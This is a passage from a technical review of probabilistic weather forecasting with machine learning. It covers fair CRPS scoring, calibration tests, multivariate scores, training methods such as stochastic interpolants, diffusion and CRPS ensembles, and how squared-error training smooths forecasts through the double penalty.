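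The correction is small for larger ensembles. When Ferro applied it to two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the CRPS fell from 51 to 49 mm per month for ECMWF and from 42 to 39 for Météo-France. The ranking did not change, and the standard errors of 6.5 to 8.8 were larger than the corrections.

The correction is still needed when the ensembles being compared are the same size. The missing credit is proportional to the spread divided by the ensemble size M, so the wider of two four-member ensembles loses more. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) compares random sets of four generated members with the four members of a physical model, and for this reason does not call the comparison unbiased.

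The direction of the bias also depends on the score. According to *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), the uncorrected logarithmic score favours too much spread in small ensembles, while the uncorrected CRPS favours too little. Tuning a small ensemble on either score would therefore give it the wrong spread.

*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes that the fair CRPS is fair only if the members are independent draws from one distribution. If all members are identical, the ensemble effectively has one member, and no useful fair score exists. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a diffusion-based weather model, uses the uncorrected CRPS partly because its larger ensembles had to reuse a limited set of starting states, so their members were not fully independent.

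The fair score can also fail to penalize a member that is far from the outcome. If one of two members equals the outcome exactly and the other is a distance d away, the average distance to the outcome is d/2 and the credit for spread is also d/2, so the score is zero however large d is. The same happens in larger ensembles when all members but one equal the outcome. This matters most to developers who use the score as a training loss. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes a compromise, the "almost fair" CRPS, which is a weighted average of the fair and uncorrected versions.

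A forecaster who deliberately chooses the ensemble members needs a different score. Ferro cites Bröcker's result that the uncorrected CRPS is best when the members sit at evenly spaced quantiles, which for two members are the 25th and 75th percentiles. If users will treat the ensemble as the exact distribution, the uncorrected score measures the quality of the forecast they will receive. Ferro thinks forecasters seldom intend the ensemble to be used this way and usually mean the members as a sample.

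### Checking calibration

A score is a single number, so it doesn't show what is wrong with a forecast. Forecasters therefore also test for calibration, which means that the outcomes behave like extra members of the ensemble.

One test compares the spread of the ensemble with the error of its mean. In a perfect ensemble of M members, the expected squared error of the mean is (1 + 1/M) times the variance. So if the variance and the squared error are each averaged over many forecasts before taking square roots, the spread multiplied by √((M + 1)/M) should equal the RMSE of the ensemble mean. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) derives this factor, and GenCast's evaluation uses it. A ratio of spread to error below 1 means the forecast is overconfident. From day 3 on, ACE2.5-ERA5 had ratios within 4% of 1 for every variable McGibbon and colleagues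 tested. The six-hourly version had a better RMSE, but its spread was too wide, with a ratio of 1.15 for the 500-hectopascal height at day 3.

The other test is the rank histogram, which counts where each outcome falls among the forecast's members when they are sorted from lowest to highest. Nine members leave ten possible places, and if the outcome is another draw from the same distribution as the members, each place is equally likely. Over many forecasts the histogram should then be flat. If the spread is too small, outcomes pile up at both ends in a U shape. In the running example with half the true standard deviation and many members, 52% of outcomes fall in the lowest and highest tenths of the forecast, instead of 20%. With twice the true standard deviation, only 1% do, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. A histogram that slopes to one side indicates a biased mean.

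*FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) applies both tests to a 50-member weather ensemble. The ensemble was slightly too wide for the first 24 hours and then too narrow, and its histogram gradually flattened.

A forecast can pass these tests without being useful. In the running example, suppose a forecaster ignores the current value and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Over many days the outcomes follow that distribution, so the rank histogram is flat. The mean of a large ensemble is close to 0, with an RMSE of 1, which equals the spread. The forecast therefore passes both tests perfectly but gives no information specific to tomorrow. Its expected CRPS is 0.564, more than twice the 0.246 of the true conditional distribution.

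Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes with four forecasters, only one of whom knew the true distribution each time. All four had essentially flat histograms. One forecaster always issues the long-run distribution. Another, which they take from Hamill, assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are too high, one's are too low by the same amount, and one's are too wide. The biased students' forecasts cause pile-ups at both ends of the histogram that almost exactly fill the gaps left there by the wide forecasts, so the histogram looks almost flat even though every forecast is wrong.

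Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest (most concentrated) forecasts among those that are calibrated. Sorting the cases into groups before testing also helps. In the running example, a histogram restricted to days when the current value is near 2 would show that the long-run forecast is miscalibrated on those days, because about 88% of the next day's values would fall in the top tenth of the forecast distribution.

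The shape of a histogram can mislead in other ways. According to *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), a U shape can come from a bias that changes with the situation as well as from a narrow ensemble. Errors in the observations also push outcomes towards the ends of the histogram. In a statistical test, outcomes from nearby days or places are not independent evidence.

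Calibration at one time scale also does not guarantee calibration at another. ACE2.5-ERA5's forecasts were well calibrated for days ahead, but McGibbon and colleagues found that its simulations of annual global temperature varied too little from year to year. The observed value was above all the ensemble members more often than it would be for a calibrated ensemble.

### How far is the best forecaster from the truth?

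The expected value of a proper score is the sum of two parts, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the entropy and the divergence. The entropy is the expected score of the true distribution, and the divergence is the amount added by issuing a different forecast. For the CRPS, the divergence is the squared difference between the forecast and true cumulative probabilities, integrated over all thresholds. When two forecasters face the same outcomes, the entropy is the same for both, so the difference in their expected scores is the difference in their divergences. This makes it possible to rank them by divergence without knowing the true distribution.

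Measuring how far a forecast is from the true distribution requires knowing the lowest possible expected score. Suppose that a forecaster in the running example receives each value one step late. The best available forecast for tomorrow then has a standard deviation of 0.586 and an expected CRPS of 0.331. This forecast is perfectly calibrated and could easily win a competition against forecasters with the same delay, but its expected score is 34% above the minimum of 0.246. That minimum can be calculated algebraically for the running example, but nobody knows it for the atmosphere. Estimating it takes many outcomes from the same starting state, which only a simulator can supply.

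Meteorologists often divide the average score in a way that needs less knowledge:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of the long-run distribution, miscalibration is the penalty for probabilities that do not match the frequencies, and discrimination is the improvement from distinguishing one situation from another. In the running example, the uncertainty is 0.564. The long-run forecast has no miscalibration and no discrimination. The late forecaster has no miscalibration and a discrimination of 0.233, and the true conditional distribution has a discrimination of 0.318. We can estimate all three terms from forecasts and outcomes, but not the largest achievable discrimination.

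All proper scores put the true distribution first, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they may rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. In the table above, the forecast with half the true standard deviation has a better CRPS than the one with twice the true standard deviation, but a worse logarithmic score. An outcome two true standard deviations from the mean is four of the narrow forecast's standard deviations away. The logarithmic score grows with the square of that distance, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the miss. Which forecast is better depends on how much harm large misses do to the user.

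### Wrong dependence between variables

Evaluators usually score a weather map forecast by computing the CRPS at each grid point and averaging the results. Bonev and colleagues point out that this average is not strictly proper for the whole map, so an ensemble of physically impossible maps can achieve the lowest score. For example, suppose the temperatures in a perfect ensemble are shuffled among its members separately at each grid point. Each point keeps the same set of values, so every CRPS is unchanged, but each map now mixes temperatures from different members.

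The two towns with a forecast minimum of 3 degrees show how much this can matter. Suppose the true errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees and are always the same in both towns. The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts that are all correct for each town separately.

| Errors in the forecast | CRPS in each town | Energy score for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal (true) | 1.13 | 1.60 |
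| Independent | 1.13 | 1.71 |
| Always opposite | 1.13 | 1.95 |

The CRPS can't distinguish the three forecasts. The energy score can, but it rates the forecast with independent errors only 7% worse than the true distribution, even though that forecast gives a 0.4% chance that both towns freeze instead of 6.7%. With a modest number of cases, random variation in the scores could hide a difference of that size. *STIPP* (2026), which corrects weather forecasts over the French Alps, uses the CRPS for each quantity and the energy score for all the quantities together.

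The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, compares the observed absolute difference between each pair of places with the average absolute difference among the samples, and squares the result. The two towns always have the same temperature, so the observed difference is 0 and the correct forecast scores 0. With independent errors, the forecast temperatures differ by 2.26 degrees on average and the score is 5.1. With opposite errors, it is 10.2. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. Adding 10 degrees to every temperature in the forecast would leave it unchanged, so it has to be used with a score such as the CRPS.

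Rank histograms made separately for each variable have the same weakness, and the same kind of remedy works. When the forecast treats the two towns' errors as independent, each town's histogram is flat, but the histogram for their average temperature is U-shaped, because the true average has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the forecast average has one of only 1.4.

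## How can a model be trained to produce the whole distribution?

Strictly proper scores can be used to train a forecasting model as well as to evaluate its forecasts. A flexible network that minimises such a score over enough examples learns the true distribution, even though each example contains only one outcome. Methods differ mainly in how the network represents the distribution. It can output a few numbers that describe the distribution, such as a mean and a variance or a list of quantiles, or it can turn random numbers into samples.

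### A Gaussian with a predicted mean and variance

In the simplest method, the network takes the current state and returns a mean m̂ and a variance v̂. The loss is the logarithmic score of the Gaussian with those two values, so training is maximum likelihood. Apart from a constant, the loss for an outcome y is:

½ ln v̂ + (y − m̂)² / (2v̂)

In the running example, if the predicted mean m̂ is correct, the expected loss is ½ ln v̂ + 0.19/(2v̂), which is lowest when the predicted variance v̂ is 0.19. The fraction is large when v̂ is too small for the actual errors, and the logarithm penalises a v̂ that is larger than necessary. To draw a sample, the forecaster draws ξ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and computes m̂ + √v̂ ξ. One run of the network is enough for any number of samples, and the method is exact for the running example.

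The loss also gives more weight to examples with a smaller predicted variance. Its slope with respect to m̂ is (m̂ − y)/v̂, so the same error moves the mean 19 times as strongly on a calm day with a variance of 0.1 as on an unsettled day with a variance of 1.9. This makes sensible use of the more precise data, but if the network wrongly gives some state a large variance early in training, it learns the mean there slowly.

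With unlimited data, m̂ and v̂ approach the true conditional mean and variance whatever the shape of the distribution. But the samples are always Gaussian, so they fit a case like the double well poorly. A network can instead output several Gaussians with a weight for each, and two would fit the double well fairly closely. Kneissl and colleagues note that such mixtures can approximate any continuous density under mild assumptions.

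For maps, it is hard to represent how the errors vary together. A global weather state with 75 variables on a quarter-degree grid contains about 78 million numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 3 quadrillion distinct entries, more than any network can output. Kneissl and colleagues therefore use approximations, such as a separate variance for each number plus a small set of error patterns that all the numbers share.

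### Predicted quantiles

A network can also output several quantiles, for instance the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile. For the quantile at level q, the loss for a forecast f is:

q (y − f) if the outcome y is above f, and (1 − q)(f − y) if it is below

The training loss is the sum of these losses over the chosen levels. Twice their average over all levels from 0 to 1 equals the CRPS, so training on many quantiles is close to training on the CRPS. To draw a sample, the forecaster picks a random level between 0 and 1 and interpolates between the two nearest quantiles. In the running example, ten steps from a start of 2, the 30th percentile is 0.206 and the 40th is 0.460, so a random level of 0.35 gives 0.333. The exact 35th percentile is 0.336.

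Quantile regression assumes no particular shape for the distribution and needs only one run of the network. However, a forecaster with nine quantiles has to guess how far the highest and lowest tenths extend. Separately trained outputs can also cross, with the predicted 60th percentile below the 50th. Each quantile describes a single number, so the method doesn't determine how forecast errors in two towns are related. If the forecaster draws a separate random level for each town, the sampled errors are independent, and if both towns share a level, the errors always rise and fall together. The loss doesn't indicate which is right. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) also cites recent tests in which quantile regression was miscalibrated in practice.

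### A network with random inputs

The generative methods produce samples from the distribution without describing it. In the most direct of them, the network takes the current state and a list of random numbers and outputs one sample. A new list gives another sample.

To train it, developers run the network at least twice from the same state, with different random numbers, and compute the fair CRPS of the resulting small ensemble. With two samples a and b, the loss is:

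½ (|a − y| + |b − y|) − ½ |a − b|

The running example shows why this leads to the right spread. Suppose the network has already learned the mean and returns 0.9x + cξ, where c is still to be learned and the true kicks have standard deviation k = 0.436. The gap between a sample and the outcome has variance c² + k², and the gap between two samples has variance 2c². The average size of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected loss is:

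√(2/π) √(c² + k²) − c/√π

At c = 0 the slope of this expression is negative, so training pushes the samples apart. The slope reaches zero when 2c² = c² + k², so c = k.

The method's main attraction is that it draws a sample in one run of the network. Training takes more computation because each example needs one run per ensemble member. Bonev and colleagues trained FourCastNet 3 with 16 members, and the longest of its three training stages took 78 hours on 1,024 GPUs.

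Because the average CRPS over grid points ignores dependence between them, models trained on it also tend to produce maps with too little fine detail. Bonev and colleagues add a second CRPS term for the map's wave components, so that a lack of short waves raises the loss. This removes one way for an unphysical ensemble to get a good score, but the loss is still not strictly proper for the whole map because the added term scores the components one at a time. Training on the energy score instead accounts for the dependence, though only weakly in cases like the two towns.

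### Samples built in many small steps

Diffusion models generate each sample gradually. In training, developers mix the true future state y with Gaussian noise ξ, for example as (1 − t)y + tξ, with noise level t between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the current state, and is trained to predict y with a squared-error loss. To forecast, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, lowering the noise level each time until a clean state remains. Some versions add fresh noise along the way.

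Flow matching can use the same mixture, but the network learns to predict y − ξ, the direction from the noise to the data. The sampler then starts from a random point and follows the learned directions without adding more noise.

Both methods learn the joint distribution of a whole map without a formula for it, and computing the loss takes one run of the network per example. But at forecast time, each ensemble member needs many runs for every time step.

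### The stochastic interpolant

The next state of a system is usually much closer to the current state than to pure noise. Chen and colleagues therefore start from the current state and build a path from there to the future state. The path runs over an artificial time s, from 0 to 1, which has nothing to do with the physical time between the two states. For a current state x and a future state y, the path is:

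I(s) = α(s) x + β(s) y + σ(s) W(s)

Here W is a Wiener process, the running total of tiny independent Gaussian increments. It starts at 0 and has variance s at time s, so at each time s it has the same distribution as √s ξ. At s = 0, α is 1 and β is 0, so the path starts at x. At s = 1, α and σ are 0 and β is 1, so the path ends at y. In between, the path is a weighted sum of x and y plus noise. Chen and colleagues use α = 1 − s, σ = ε(1 − s) with an adjustable noise level ε, and either β = s or β = s².

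Over a short interval ds, the path changes by R ds plus a fresh random kick σ dW, where

R(s) = α′ x + β′ y + σ′ W(s)

and the dash marks a rate of change with s. R depends on the future state y, which a forecaster does not have. So the network b learns to predict R from the current point on the path, the time s and the starting state x. One training step goes as follows:

1. Pick two consecutive states, x and y, from the record.
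2. Draw a random time s between 0 and 1 and a random ξ.
3. Compute I(s) and R(s), with √s ξ in place of W(s).
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared distance between b(I(s), s, x) and R(s).

No step simulates the whole path, because one random point on it is enough.

To forecast, the sampler places a point Z at the current state x and solves the stochastic differential equation

dZ = b(Z, s, x) ds + σ(s) dW

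from s = 0 to s = 1. In practice it divides the interval into short steps of length Δs, and at each one moves Z by bΔs and adds a Gaussian kick with variance σ²Δs. The final value of Z is one sample of the next state. Repeating the procedure with new kicks gives an ensemble, and the same network can produce rollouts without further training.

### Why squared error does not remove the spread here

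Minimizing squared error gives only a conditional mean, yet diffusion, flow-matching and interpolant models all train on squared error and produce varied samples. They learn the mean of R (or, in a diffusion model, of the clean state) given a noisy intermediate point, rather than the mean of the future given only the present.

For example, suppose a ball on the hilltop of the double well ends at exactly −1 or 1 with equal probability, and take β = s and ε = 1. Suppose also that random kicks have carried the sampler's point to 0.25 halfway along the path, at s = 0.5. Of the training paths that passed through 0.25 at that time, 88% ended at 1. The conditional mean of the future is therefore 0.76, and the drift carries the point to the right. If the kicks had carried it to −0.25, the drift would carry it to the left. The kicks determine which valley the point reaches, and the regression only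 supplies the average direction from its current position.

Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution is exact if the drift is exact. In one dimension, take any smooth function φ and follow the average of φ(I) along the training paths. Its rate of change is the average of R φ′(I) plus σ²/2 times the average of φ″(I). Because φ′(I) depends only on the point I, replacing R with its average over all paths through that point, which is the drift b, leaves this rate unchanged. The average of φ(Z) for the sampler's point Z therefore obeys the same equation from the same start, and Z and I have the same distribution at every s. At s = 1 this is the conditional distribution of the future state. The training loss needs to recover only the average of R at each point, because the equation depends on R only through that average.

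When the future state is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, ordinary algebra is enough. For fixed x, the point I(s) has mean M = αx + βm and variance

V = β²v + sσ²

because the future state and the noise are independent. R is a combination of the same two random quantities, so R and I are jointly Gaussian, and the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of I. The drift is therefore linear:

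b = M′ + a (I − M), with a = (ββ′v + sσσ′) / V

Now let D be the distance of the sampler's point from M. Over a short time ds, the drift multiplies D by 1 + a ds, and the noise adds an independent kick with variance σ² ds. Multiplying a quantity by 1 + a ds multiplies its variance by about 1 + 2a ds, so the variance U of the sampler's point changes at the rate:

U′ = 2aU + σ²

Differentiating V gives 2ββ′v + 2sσσ′ + σ², which equals 2aV + σ². U satisfies the same equation and both start at 0, so U = V for all s. At s = 1, β is 1 and σ is 0, so the samples have variance v. Their mean is m, and they are Gaussian because the equation is linear with Gaussian noise.

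The table shows this calculation for the running example, starting from 2, with α = σ = 1 − s and β = s.

| s | Mean of the samplers' points | Variance | Share of the variance due to the real future | Slope a of the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | – | −0.81 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.153 | 8% | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.173 | 28% | −0.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.85 | 0.154 | 70% | −0.29 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.190 | 100% | 1.00 |

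For most of the path the slope is negative, and the drift pulls the points together while the noise scatters them. Near the end the noise fades, the slope turns positive, and the drift spreads the points to the width of the true distribution.

If the sampler used the same drift without the kicks, D would stay at 0 and every run would end at 1.80, the conditional mean. Any deterministic equation has this limitation because it has only one path from a given starting point. *Variational Optimality of Föllmer Processes in Generative Diffusions* (2026) gives this as the reason a model that starts from one known state needs noise.

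Flow matching doesn't need random kicks because it starts from a random point. *DAISI* (2025), which uses such a model to combine forecasts with observations, restates the theorem that this deterministic flow carries a Gaussian to the target distribution. If the future is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the flow moves the starting point ξ to m + √v ξ, the same formula that a network with a predicted mean and variance uses.

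### How many steps a sampler needs

The proof assumes infinitely short steps. The table gives the variance of one-step-ahead samples in the running example, for samplers that use the exact drift but take a few equal steps with the simplest stepping rule. The correct variance is 0.19.

| Steps | Interpolant from the current state, with kicks | Flow from random noise, without kicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
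| 2 | 0.277 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.199 | 0.138 |
| Very many | 0.190 | 0.190 |

With a single step, the flow model outputs only the conditional mean, because pure noise contains no information about the future and the mean is the best prediction from it. With ten steps, its samples still have only 73% of the correct variance. This may be one reason why, in *StocBench*, samplers that used a fixed calculation weakened the small swirls of a fluid. The interpolant's samples have too much variance here because ε = 1 is more noise than the example needs. One step would be exact if ε² were 0.19, but choosing that value requires knowing the variance in advance. More careful stepping rules reduce both errors.

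Kneissl and colleagues attribute the problem to the squared-error loss. Each backward step in a diffusion model needs the distribution of the clean state given the noisy one, but a model trained with this loss learns only the mean of that distribution. The mean is enough when the steps are very short, but the missing variance matters when there are few steps.

One remedy, which De Bortoli and colleagues proposed in 2025, is to give the denoising network random inputs and train it on a proper score, so that it learns the full distribution at every noise level. According to Kneissl and colleagues, this makes training 1.3 to 7 times slower. They instead have the network output a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians for the noise, so the scores can be computed exactly without samples.

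In *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to improve ordinary CRPS training. They trained weather models to jump 12 hours, 1 day, 3 days or 5 days ahead in one step. At 3 and 5 days the models overfitted, with the training loss still falling while the loss on new data rose. They then gave the network an extra input during training, the true future with a random amount of noise added. At forecast time this extra input is pure noise, and one run of the network still produces a sample. Ordinary CRPS training is the special case in which the extra input is always pure noise. For one network design, the change lowered the CRPS by 0.7% at 12 hours, 1.8% at 1 day, 9.4% at 3 days and 7.0% at 5 days, with the largest gains where much of the future was uncertain.

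### Work that builds on the interpolant

Chen and colleagues found that training gradients were more stable with β = s² than with β = s. They explain that, in general, the drift stays finite near the start of the path only if β begins with a slope of zero, as s² does.

The sampler's noise level can be changed after training. Replacing σ with a different noise level g requires a correction to the drift that depends on the distribution of I(s), and this correction can be computed from the learned drift. One choice of g minimises the effect of errors in the learned drift and gives a Föllmer process, a type of random path from a fixed point to a chosen distribution that Föllmer described in 1986. For α = 1 − s, β = s and σ = ε(1 − s), this choice is g = ε√(1 − s²).

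Researchers have since applied the method to weather forecasting. *Xaurora* (2026) connects each state of the atmosphere to the next by the same kind of path, starting from a large pretrained weather model. *Training-Free Bayesian Filtering with Generative Emulators* (2026) shows how to correct a generative forecaster with new observations without retraining it, and extends the procedure to interpolants.

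*Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* points out that the exact result holds only with infinite data and a sufficiently flexible network. Spitzer and colleagues prove that any error in the conditional mean also produces an error in the generated distribution. In the Gaussian calculation, for example, if the drift contains a wrong mean in place of m, the samples still have variance v but centre on the wrong value. An interpolant model therefore still has to learn the conditional mean, as a point forecaster does.

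In *Generative forecasting with joint probability models*, Wyrod, Chattopadhyay and Venturi (2025) train a model to learn the joint distribution of several successive states. To forecast, they generate many short trajectories, find the one whose earlier part best matches the recent history, and use its last state. On two standard chaotic systems, this method gave better short-term forecasts and more accurate long-run statistics than models of the next state alone. Finding a close match should become much harder as the number of variables grows, so success on small systems may not carry over to weather maps.

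### Comparing the methods

Most published comparisons change the network, the data and the training method together. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training one weather model, ATLAS, in three ways. All three versions use the same Transformer design, except that the CRPS version has extra layers for its random inputs. They predict the change over the next six hours on a one-degree grid, and a shared decoder then restores the quarter-degree detail. The network also receives the previous state, because coarsening the grid destroys the Markov property (Kovachki, *Data-Driven Weather Prediction*).

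The researchers trained the models on weather from 1980 to 2019. They then made 15-day forecasts with 56 ensemble members, starting from 28 dates in 2020, and compared each version with GenCast, the diffusion model.

| Training method | Parameters | Training steps | Seconds per six-hour step | Skill compared with GenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic interpolant | 2.4 billion | 300,000 | 94 | Better for about a week, then no detectable difference |
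| Diffusion | 2.4 billion | 300,000 | 88 | About equal, but worse for the 500-hectopascal height |
| CRPS with random inputs | 3.3 billion | 600,000 | 3.3 | Worse for two days, better around days 8 to 10 |

All three also beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over most of the 15 days. Kossaifi and colleagues conclude that their design works well with any of the three methods. The evidence supports similar skill, but not identical skill, because the significance tests compare each version with GenCast, not with the other versions, and use only 28 starting dates from a single year. The shared decoder may also hide differences between the methods. It is deterministic and trained on absolute error, so none of them samples the finest detail at random. The interpolant's forecasts had slightly too little variance at the finest scales, roughly those that the decoder alone supplies.

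The three versions of ATLAS differ far more in computing time than in skill. A 15-day forecast, made in 60 steps of six hours, takes about 94 minutes per member with the interpolant, 88 with diffusion and just over 3 with the CRPS model, all on the same type of GPU. GenCast took 140 seconds per step but needs only 30 steps of 12 hours, or 70 minutes, so the two slower ATLAS versions take longer per forecast than GenCast but have twice the time resolution. The CRPS model required more computation in training, with about four times as many network runs as the others, because it trained for twice as many steps and ran the network twice in each.

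The CRPS ensemble was also too narrow. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that the term in the loss that rewards accuracy gives a stronger training signal than the term that rewards spread. The two terms balance exactly at the true spread, as the running example showed, so any imbalance must come from the training process or from limited data. Overfitting of the kind Park and colleagues found could also make the ensemble too narrow, because a network that has partly memorised its examples is overconfident on new ones.

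Greenbury and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about CRPS training. They compared it with flow matching on four simulated two-dimensional systems, including a turbulent fluid and a quantum fluid, with matched network sizes and computing budgets. They mainly tested coverage, meaning whether, for example, 90% of outcomes fall inside the forecasts' 90% intervals. The CRPS models were much faster than flow-matching models that worked in a compressed version of the data, and had better coverage both for single steps and in rollouts. Flow matching on the uncompressed data had comparable coverage to the CRPS models but was even slower. Compression did not noticeably harm the CRPS models.

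The four simulators are deterministic, however, and the forecasters received nearly all the information that determines the future. The true conditional distribution was therefore almost a single point, and the spread of the forecasts mainly reflected what the networks had not learned. A method that represents its own errors well may not reproduce real randomness as well.

When Chen and colleagues generated video one frame at a time, their interpolant, which starts from the previous frame, produced videos statistically closer to real ones than a flow-matching model that starts from noise. This held on both datasets they tested, with equal training for the two models. A generative model that takes many steps can still be faster than a simulator. On a randomly forced fluid, 200 steps of their interpolant took 0.05 seconds, while the numerical solver took 8 seconds on the same GPU.

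## What has happened when turbulence and weather models were trained each way?

Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to one of two neighbouring towns, each equally likely, and leave the other calm. A forecast that puts the storm in one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 metres per second in both towns, for a total squared error of 800, so its expected squared error is 400. Forecasting calm in both towns also gives 400. Forecasting 10 metres per second in both gives 100 for each town, or 200 in total. This forecast is the conditional mean and has the lowest expected squared error, even though a moderate wind in both towns can't happen.

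Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It was a problem long before machine learning, because a detailed physical model that put a storm slightly out of place could score worse than a coarse model that predicted no storm. It is a bigger problem for networks trained on squared error, because they learn to blur their forecasts.

### How strong should a misplaced storm be?

A wave can stand in for the storm. Suppose the true wave has amplitude A. The forecast has the right wavelength, but it is shifted by an angle δ (360 degrees is one whole wavelength) and has c times the true amplitude. Averaged over a wavelength, the squared error is:

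½A² (1 + c² − 2c cos δ)

A forecast with no wave (c = 0) has an error of ½A². A full-strength wave (c = 1) has an error of A²(1 − cos δ), which is worse than no wave once the shift δ exceeds 60 degrees, or a sixth of a wavelength. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but puts the break-even point at about half a wavelength, where a full-strength wave has four times the error of no wave. The error is smallest in between, at c = cos δ. With a shift of a sixth of a wavelength, a half-strength wave has an error of ⅜A², lower than either.

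Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general rule. Let the truth Y have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the forecast X have mean 0, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The average of X² is σ², the average of Y² is 1 and the average of XY is σρ, so:

expected squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The error's slope with respect to σ is 2σ − 2ρ, which is zero when σ = ρ. The best forecast therefore has ρ times the true amplitude, and its remaining error is 1 − ρ². In the running example, the starting value has a correlation of 0.35 with the outcome ten steps ahead, and the best forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.35.

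A global map is a sum of waves of many lengths. Its squared error is the sum of the squared errors at each length, so the rule applies to each length separately. Meteorologists label the lengths by wavenumber, roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, so wavenumber 100 means a wavelength of about 400 km. Large patterns stay predictable for days, so their ρ stays near 1, while small ones soon become unpredictable and the amplitude that minimizes their squared error falls towards zero.

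Subich and colleagues tracked how smoothing developed as they trained a coarse version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's deterministic weather model. At wavenumber 100, the network learned to smooth temperature before it learned to predict it. The amplitude of its forecasts fell quickly at the start of training until it matched the correlation, then recovered only as far as the correlation improved. When they later extended training to three-day forecasts, the smoothing increased with lead time.

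### The missing energy in weather models

Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a forecast with the best amplitude, ρ times the true one, has ρ² times the true energy at that scale. The missing share, 1 − ρ², is the conditional variance. Garg and colleagues prove this for each scale of a weather map and check it on ten machine-learning models, all started from the same 30 dates across the four seasons.

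Seven of the ten models were trained on squared error, and all seven lost energy at small scales as the forecast lengthened. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, their energy on day 1 was close to the real atmosphere's up to about wavenumber 150. It had fallen below half the real atmosphere's at wavenumber 80, a wavelength of about 500 km, by day 5, and at wavenumber 30 by day 15. If misplacement were the only error, a typical position error of about 65 km would be enough to halve the energy of a 500 km wave.

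The other three models, ATLAS, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS ENS, learned to produce a distribution and kept their small-scale energy. ATLAS had too much, and the excess grew with lead time.

A comparison of ten finished models can't isolate the effect of the loss, since they also differ in design, size and data. Two of them, AIFS and AIFS ENS, come close to a controlled pair. They have the same type of network, about the same number of parameters, and the same sources of training data. The main difference is that AIFS ENS takes random inputs and was trained with a version of the CRPS. Of the two, only AIFS lost its fine detail. Pangu-Weather, which was trained with squared error, is a less clear case, because Garg and colleagues describe it in one place as having too little fine-scale energy on day 1 and in another as having too much.

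*Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* (2026) explains that blurring also breaks physical laws. Every possible future obeys the equations of motion, but the equations are nonlinear, so the average of the futures generally doesn't. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or from the west, the mean wind is zero and so is its kinetic energy, although the wind has kinetic energy in both futures. In practice, the harm shows up in forecasts of extremes. For Storm Ciarán, leading machine-learning models forecast the track correctly but underestimated the strongest surface winds by 8 to 9 metres per second compared with ECMWF's physical model.

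The same preprint describes a test on a quantity that jumps at random between 100 possible values. One network was trained with squared error to predict the next value, and another was trained to output a probability for each value. Their RMSEs on new data were 0.579 and 0.577, so they would seem equally good by that measure alone. But the second network's probabilities were almost exactly right, while the first network didn't produce any. To score it on probabilities, the researchers gave it full confidence in the possible value nearest its prediction, which by construction scored terribly.

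### Sharpening the forecast by changing the loss

Subich and colleagues asked whether a deterministic model could produce sharp maps without any attempt to represent the distribution. They rewrote squared error so that the amplitude and the placement of each scale appear separately. If a forecast has amplitude F at some scale, the truth has amplitude T, and C is the correlation between them at that scale, the squared error is:

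(F − T)² + 2FT (1 − C)

The second term is the penalty for misplaced features, and a forecaster can shrink it by shrinking F. The new loss removes this discount by replacing FT with the larger of F² and T²:

(F − T)² + 2 max(F², T²) (1 − C)

Now reducing the forecast's amplitude below the true amplitude leaves the second term unchanged and increases the first. The best amplitude is F = T, no matter how poor the correlation is.

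Subich and colleagues used this loss to retrain an existing version of GraphCast. The retraining took about 26 days of computing on a single GPU, while training a comparable model from scratch takes about a year on similar hardware. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the true energy at wavenumber 32, which they treat as an effective resolution of 1,250 km. They give 160 km for the retrained model.

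The two figures rest on different criteria, though. The retrained model no longer loses much energy at any scale, so the first criterion gave no clear figure for it. The 160 km figure is instead the scale below which its long forecasts have too much energy. The improvement is large, but "eight times finer" compares the scale where one model loses energy with the scale where the other begins to have too much. An intermediate version, trained only on single six-hour steps, began to show excess energy at about 450 km, and its longer forecasts were less accurate at all scales.

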